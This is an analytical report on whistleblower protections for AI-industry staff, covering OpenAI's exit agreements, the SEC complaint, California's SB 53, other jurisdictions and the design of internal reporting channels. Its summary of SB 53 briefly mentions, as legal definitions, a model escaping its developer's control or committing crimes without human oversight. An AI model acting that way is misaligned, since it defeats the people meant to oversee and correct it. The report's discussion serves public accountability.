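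The signature of OpenAI's chief executive shows that he approved the documents. He may not have read every clause, since chief executives sign many papers, but signing makes his ignorance harder to excuse. That OpenAI never carried out the threat is a weak defense, because an employee who believes a threat will keep quiet, and the company then has no need to carry it out.

OpenAI backed down on May 23, telling former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also promised to remove the language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, unless the company had likewise agreed not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked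 hard for us". Staff had been raising concerns about the restrictions, but publicity is the most likely reason that the company changed its contracts so quickly, within a week of the first article.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

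- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, so that staff can raise concerns about risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
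- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

A company could accept the first three commitments and still object to the last, since the employee would presumably decide when the other routes had failed. An impatient employee might decide that after two weeks. But a company that made only the first three commitments could ignore an anonymous complaint and then dismiss the person who published the evidence.

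OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. Platformer found the signers' public allegations thin and suggested that their contracts might explain why. This explanation is plausible. It doesn't make the allegations stronger, but it does mean that when someone under such a contract gives only a vague public warning, the vagueness is poor evidence that they have nothing specific to report.

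### The complaint to the SEC

One or more whistleblowers had also taken the contracts to the SEC. Their lawyer explains in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his firm filed a formal complaint and followed it on July 1 with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source and reported on it on July 13. Senator Chuck Grassley's office told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had given it a copy (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

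Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations by OpenAI: banning criticism with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, requiring staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, barring them from disclosing agreements that broke securities law, and making them give up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

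If the allegations are accurate, the consent requirement was the most damaging for anyone with a complaint about a launch, because they would have had to warn the company before telling the regulator. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) notes that an SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who contact the agency about possible securities violations. The rule also covers privately held companies such as OpenAI, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

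The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI, inspect every company contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and make the company tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI had dropped its threat to equity by then. But the changes it announced in May dealt with criticism and equity, and it isn't clear that they also removed the need for consent.

On August 1, Grassley asked Altman how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer could have shown whether the clause was merely badly drafted or had kept information from the government. OpenAI is not known to have published an answer, and the SEC is not known to have penalised the company.

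The whistleblowers used securities law because one of its rules applied to their contracts. It is less suited to AI safety. The SEC protects investors, so a complaint that a chatbot needed more testing would interest it mainly if the company had misled investors. Kohn still considered an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the US commodities regulator the safest way to report an AI safety concern, according to Whistleblower Network News. Such a complaint may help employees keep their jobs, but it won't necessarily affect the product.

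### What California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes protections written for AI employees. A "frontier developer" may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

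SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, and harm from the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, suggests that a court could read this definition to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the specialists who deal with catastrophic risks.

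The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count under the last of these if a person directs the model to carry it out.

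A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. Reporters and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. Contact with such evaluators was part of the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. Luskin (2025) adds in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

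If the company punishes the employee anyway, the employee can sue. They must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee substantially, because the company usually holds the records that explain a dismissal. When OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed its adult mode, outsiders could not check the stated reason. A rule like this would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but SB 53 does not cover anything close to an objection to erotica.

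A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the employer's punishment would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but Luskin criticises SB 53 for not explicitly providing for back pay or compensation. LawAI thinks damages would still be available, and is more concerned about the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. That is a very small amount for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

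SB 53 also strengthens the older, broader protection in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which bars employers from punishing any employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. Because SB 53 turned safety promises into legal duties, this protection now covers an engineer with no safety role who reports a broken promise. Contractors generally can't use either law, even though AI companies often hire them to red-team models.

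SB 53 would probably prohibit part of OpenAI's old exit agreement today. The company could not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not prevent it from trying to stop the same person from criticising a launch in a newspaper.

### The fight over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 limited the protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents and narrowed what they could report. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved.

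Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with few rules. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and Gandhi thought protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. Wiener called it a bold step to protect reports of dangerous but legal practices.

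Gandhi's concern is a better argument against protecting leaks than against protecting contractors. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosures by anyone, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. A contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would therefore expose few trade secrets. Protecting contractors would give the attorney general's staff more reports to review, but they could discard the weak ones.

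Under SB 53, an employee can report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", which by definition may not have happened yet. Wiener was therefore right that an employee can speak up beforehand, and the Public Press goes too far when it says that, apart from predictions of a rogue AI, the law protects staff only after harm has occurred. Injury and death appear in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is covered. Rosenberg also overstates the difficulty a little, because the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof. But her main point is right, because a tester who reasonably expects a model to injure ten people has no protection under the catastrophic risk provision.

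### Would SB 53 protect the Copilot Designer letters?

To be covered, an engineer who sent Shane Jones's letters to the FTC and Microsoft's board today would need a job governed by California law and an employer that is a frontier developer. Jones's job probably wasn't governed by California law, since he wrote to Washington state's senators and attorney general as his own. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Microsoft may have trained a large enough model since then, and this example assumes that it has and that the engineer works in California.

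Jones, the engineer, still isn't a covered employee. He tested the image generator in his spare time, so nobody had made him responsible for critical safety incidents.

Jones's complaint doesn't qualify under SB 53 either. Sexualised and violent pictures can harm children, but that harm falls far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the pictures don't involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. Jones also didn't describe a violation of SB 53. The law's required safety framework and its ban on misleading statements both deal with catastrophic risks, so advertising an app as suitable for children would not breach either.

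Most of the recipients Jones chose would qualify under SB 53. The FTC is a federal authority, and a committee of Microsoft's board presumably has authority over the company's engineers. His LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's directors would not qualify, so the law would not have stopped Microsoft from demanding that he delete it. He also kept his job, so he would have little to sue over.

Section 1102.5 is more promising. It would probably protect a letter to the FTC, whatever the engineer's job, if the engineer reasonably believed that marketing the app as safe for everyone was illegally deceptive. Jones supplied facts that could support such a belief but didn't accuse Microsoft of breaking a particular law. Naming the law could later help an employee show that the report was protected.

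### The same test with a skipped safety check

Suppose a large AI developer in California has published a safety framework that requires it to test, before every release, whether the model can help with biological weapons. The company launches a new model without running the test. A member of the team responsible for these tests reports this to the attorney general, and the company fires that employee a week later.

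This employee has a strong case. They work on catastrophic risks, so SB 53 almost certainly covers them, and the attorney general is on the list of recipients. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so skipping the test is itself a violation. The employee doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous, or even that it would have failed the test. The timing of the dismissal would help them argue that the report contributed to it, and the company would then need convincing evidence of another reason.

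A software engineer who learned of the skipped test could rely on section 1102.5 instead. SB 53 wouldn't explicitly protect an employee who told only a reporter, and a contractor probably couldn't rely on either law.

The case also depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the framework required only "appropriate" testing, the employee would have to prove that skipping this test violated that requirement. The company could also change the framework before launching, since SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and explain a material change. An employee who objected in the meantime might have to argue that the launch posed a catastrophic danger.

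The GPT-4o dispute would be even harder. OpenAI finished its tests in about a week, and staff expected the model to pass. Unless OpenAI's framework had set a minimum testing period, an employee reporting the same facts today would have trouble showing either a violation or a catastrophic danger. Even if they reasonably thought the company had been reckless, their complaint might not be protected.

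### Protection in other places

New York law gives an employee in that position more protection. The state's RAISE Act relies on an existing whistleblower law to protect employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law covers people who reasonably believe that an activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike California's SB 53, it has no threshold of 50 casualties, and LawAI notes that a significant danger to one person can be enough. A New York employee who warned that a chatbot was encouraging a suicidal teenager would therefore have a much better claim than a Californian relying on SB 53. Illinois's general whistleblower law has covered reports of a similar danger since January 2025.

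In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members, which could matter where both partners work in the AI industry. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces an imminent danger. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company breached EU law. The directive may be of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco, whose claim against an American employer would normally go to an American court.

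The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law. It would cover the same "substantial and specific" dangers that federal employees can already report, and would bar contracts that force staff to settle future disputes in private arbitration.

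The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 organisations had written in support of it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

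As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is known to have become law. If Congress passed Grassley's version, an employee who foresaw something like the Hugging Face hack could warn the government without having to identify a law the company had broken. An employee who objected only that a launch was too rushed would still have to explain what danger that created.

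## What would make an internal channel good enough that staff need not go outside?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often their internal channels work, because complaints settled inside rarely become public and an engineer who notices a fault and keeps quiet leaves no record. The whistleblower support group AIWI has collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of people who spoke up. AIWI observes that in most of them, the person raised the concern inside first and went outside after that failed. This pattern is to be expected, since AIWI would probably never have heard about a complaint that the company dealt with properly.

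Other warnings fail without leaving the company. On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test operation, sent an 890-word email about safety to the division's head and other executives and lawyers (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He also complained about the backup drivers' behaviour and proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). Five days later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

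The public learned of the email in December, when The Information published it. Miller had left for another job in March. His proposal might well have mattered, because the lone backup driver may have been watching a television show during the crash, according to Gizmodo. Five days is not long for a large company to act, though taking some cars off the road is faster than retraining a model.

If the car had missed the pedestrian, outsiders would probably never have heard of Miller's email. AI companies may have similar unleaked emails about products that haven't visibly hurt anyone yet. They presumably also have unleaked warnings that turned out to be wrong.

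### Evidence from ordinary companies

The largest study of internal reporting, the accounting paper *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports that staff had submitted at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies whose staff used the system more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one of the heavier users, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The association was stronger over three years.

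These differences are modest, and the reports may not have caused them. Companies that were growing fast, or had weak internal controls and signs of manipulated earnings, used their systems less, according to a passage from the study quoted by Internal Auditor. Such companies might attract more lawsuits no matter how their staff reported problems. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but a chief executive's honesty is hard to measure, and an honest one would probably both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The one-year gap shows only that the reports came before the lawsuits.

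*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argues that a high number of internal reports doesn't necessarily mean a company has more problems, and may mean that its managers want to hear about them. A company can easily reach zero reports by not telling anyone that its hotline exists. Yet many executive teams aimed for zero, according to compliance officers who spoke to Stubben and Welch. The two professors reported this in an article for NAVEX, the hotline vendor that supplied their data.

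These results may not apply to AI companies. The reports in the study concerned problems such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can usually establish whether somebody broke a rule, but whether a chatbot is ready for teenagers is a matter of judgment. AI companies are also growing very fast, and in the study fast growth was associated with less use of internal systems.

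Most whistleblowers seem to raise the problem with their employer first. The SEC told Congress in 2021 that three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for published whistleblowing policies. The figure leaves out everyone whose company fixed the problem, so it doesn't measure how often internal reports succeed.

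Reporting inside can be risky. Under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, someone who reports a securities violation only to their employer, and not to the SEC, isn't protected from retaliation by the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law on financial whistleblowing. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research finding that internal whistleblowers bring more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, but this figure exaggerates the risk and is a weaker reason for caution. If nearly everyone reports inside first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve internal reports, even if going outside is just as dangerous.

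### What the AI companies offer

OpenAI has published the most about its internal channels. In January 2026 it replaced a three-page policy with a 13-page one, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers contractors and interns as well as employees. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, defined as any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include biased or unsafe outputs and gaps in "launch processes". An employee could therefore use the policy to object to a chatbot that flirts with teenagers, even though the harm is far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

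OpenAI wants staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team, or anonymously to the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance reply without learning who they are. Compliance consults experts on the subject. It may then conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

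This review is meant to check whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information", which is a useful test. If the executives who approved Bard never saw that two reviewers wanted to block it, a review like this could have caught the omission. But Compliance isn't asked to judge whether the executives decided well, and OpenAI points out that the process is not a formal investigation.

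OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, in most cases, to send an update within 30 days. AIWI praised these deadlines, but they appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the employee when the review is finished, which could be after the launch. AIWI judged that the company had at least partly adopted 8 of its 13 recommendations, and found no way to appeal the outcome.

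Staff may report to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI first. They may not go to the press, since OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. The policy also lists the use of unapproved communication channels, under both record-keeping and security. Some of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had used Signal, so this gives the company some support in its dispute with them.

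Anthropic describes three channels for its staff: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. It has since published its policy on the anonymous channel. According to AIWI, people at outside research and evaluation groups also seem able to use this channel, which is unusual. But the channel covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't made public. An employee who thought a launch was unwise but within the rules would have to use the forum or talk to a manager.

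Much less is public about the other companies. *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains several developers' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Google said its staff could report breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI to outsiders. It also appears to have promised the strictest deadlines, with an outcome within 90 days and a right to go to regulators if it missed them. xAI's policy covered only violations of the law, so it would have been little use to someone who found Grok's pictures harmful but wasn't sure they were illegal. Neither company had published the internal policies behind these answers. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Meta had a hotline and mentioned a whistleblowing policy in its code of conduct. The most detailed public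 description of Microsoft's channel may still be Shane Jones's account of an inbox without tracking numbers.

The Future of Life Institute also scored the policies in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had similar averages but different strengths. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy easy to find and 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored 0 and 10 on the same items. The scores are from November 2025, before OpenAI's new policy.

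A policy can read well and still fail in practice. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, a field study of company hotlines, noted how little was known about how hotlines respond to real allegations. AI companies could supply some evidence of how their own channels work by publishing how many reports they receive, how long they take to answer, and how many of those who reported have since left. According to AIWI, none of the major AI companies publishes such figures. It cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so publishing them is feasible.

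### Do staff know and trust these channels?

The evidence on this is thin, and most of it comes from people who campaign for better channels. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI developers, and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about" the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically heard when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that's true, a company could discourage staff from using its hotline without threatening anyone.

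*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% includes people who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. The poll is best treated as weak evidence that worries about money and reputation keep people quiet.

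The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance and other industries. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority or support to act on them. AIWI and Coventry University have been running an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AIWI says it covers barriers to speaking up and the channels people use, but no results are known yet.

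A company's survey of its own staff may understate their concerns. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) describes a consulting firm whose employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantive concern. The result may not apply to other firms, but it is a reason to doubt figures like the 94% of Cruise respondents who agreed that safety was a top priority.

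### The channel that California requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. These employees can use it to report the same catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53's transparency rules that they can report to the attorney general. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use it too, but only to report a violation of the law.

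The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive it, as Tech Policy Press explains. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to National Law Review.

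The quarterly report is probably the most valuable part, because a manager can't quietly suppress a complaint that the directors will read. But these intervals suit a long investigation better than a launch. An employee who complained on the first day of a week-long test like GPT-4o's might get the first update three weeks after the release, and the directors might hear about the complaint two months after that.

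SB 53 lets employees use the channel if they report in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. LawAI points out that someone who reports honestly on weak evidence may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if their identity gets out and the company punishes them.

In January 2026 AIWI noted that OpenAI's new policy didn't promise monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do both, but its staff can't tell from the policy. But OpenAI doesn't limit who may use the Integrity Line, so an engineer with no safety role can report a concern that SB 53 wouldn't require OpenAI to accept.

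### One report, handled two ways

Suppose a company plans to open its chatbot to teenagers on March 16. On March 2, an engineer from another team tries the app at home. She tells the chatbot 20 times that she is 13 and has a headache, and 6 times it recommends an adult dose of a painkiller.

She emails the company's address for AI concerns, which five people read. One of them thinks the model is at fault and forwards the message to the model team. Someone there replies that the filter for teenagers should have caught it, and copies in a product manager who is on leave. None of them is responsible for answering her, though each has behaved reasonably.

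On March 13, the executive in charge reviews the launch with the test results and a list of known faults. The painkiller problem isn't on the list because nobody copies reports there from the inbox. The app launches on time. The engineer can't tell whether someone weighed her report and accepted the risk or it is still waiting for the manager to return. If she writes again, her message goes to the same five people.

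The company lost track of the report the first time somebody forwarded it. After that, each person could assume someone else was handling it, and no record showed that it was still open.

Software companies commonly track security faults one by one, and Jones wanted Microsoft to do the same for AI problems. Under such a process, the engineer fills in a form with her prompt, the answers, the version of the app and the rate of 6 in 20. She gets a tracking number, and the fault goes straight onto the list for the launch review. The next day somebody repeats her test and gets the same result. They rate the fault serious and assign it to a named product manager with a deadline of March 10. If that manager is on leave, the missed deadline is visible and a deputy takes over.

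On March 10 the deputy answers in writing that the app will carry a warning not to rely on it for medical advice, and that the model won't change. The engineer doubts that a 13-year-old with a headache will read the warning. She appeals to a safety officer who doesn't report to the head of the product. The officer reads both sides, repeats the test, and tells the executive that the warning doesn't solve the problem. The executive can delay the launch, block questions about medicine for teenagers, or launch as planned and write down why.

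With this channel, the chatbot may still launch on March 16 with only a warning, but the executive has to make that decision, and the engineer knows who made it and why.

A report needs more than a tracking number. Microsoft's security staff answered Jones promptly, but they closed his case as outside their remit. A company would need a rule that nobody can close a report just because it belongs to another team. Whoever received it would have to hand it over and stay responsible for it until someone on that team accepted it.

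The appeal also has to go to someone who didn't approve what the employee is objecting to. For Meta's chatbot rules, that would have excluded the legal, policy and engineering staff, who had approved them.

This process works best for a fault that someone can reproduce. It would help less with a complaint that a week of testing is too short, but it could still require the owner to answer a precise question, such as which tests the team would have run with another week.

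### What a company might say against it

Requiring the company to answer serious reports before launch gives staff some power to delay it, although neither the engineer nor the safety officer in the example has a veto. An employee who disliked the product could file 50 reports the night before. The company could let only the serious ones hold up the launch, but whoever rates the reports would then have a lot of influence, so staff should also be able to appeal against a rating. Investigating and answering the serious reports might still take a few days, and that delay would be a real though usually small loss to people who would benefit from the product.

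Most concerns are probably minor, and a company that treated each one as an emergency would get little else done, so it should sort them quickly. The companies in Stubben and Welch's study received fewer than 2,000 reports each on average, which a large company can handle. It is hard to tell whether a concern is minor without looking into it. "The image generator does something odd when I type 'car accident'" sounds trivial, but someone has to try the prompt to find out how serious the problem is.

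Confidentiality is the most serious of these objections. A report that a model can help with biological weapons shouldn't appear in full on a list that hundreds of people can read. The company can restrict the details to a few people and show everyone else only the report's number, its severity and whether it is still open. Protecting the employee who filed it is harder. Even if an anonymous hotline hides the employee's name, the contents may reveal that the author is one of three people who ran a particular test.

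Staff also need to know which restricted test results they may attach to an internal report. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI says he mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, a company could spare its staff any doubt by stating in its policy what they may attach.

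### What no channel can fix

Even if a channel delivers an objection to the person who decides, that person may still disagree. Microsoft kept Copilot Designer on the market and OpenAI went on developing adult mode after both companies had heard the objections, so better tracking would probably not have changed either decision.

OpenAI asks staff who object to a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That's fair, and an employee who gets a careful answer may well accept it. But the company is judging its own reasoning, and an internal appeal eventually reaches someone with no superior. At Meta, for example, the chief executive also chairs the board.

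Staff can't use an internal channel to object to a launch they haven't heard of, such as Microsoft's test of Bing in India. A channel also does little for someone who stays quiet to protect unvested shares. A company could address that separately by changing how it pays people who leave.

An employee whose objection has been heard and rejected may still have good reason to go to a regulator. A good internal channel would make their case much stronger, because they could point to a dated report, a test that somebody else had repeated, and a written explanation from the person who accepted the risk. But New Mexico used the written objections of Meta's safety staff against the company in court, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that executives never explain in writing why they accepted a risk.
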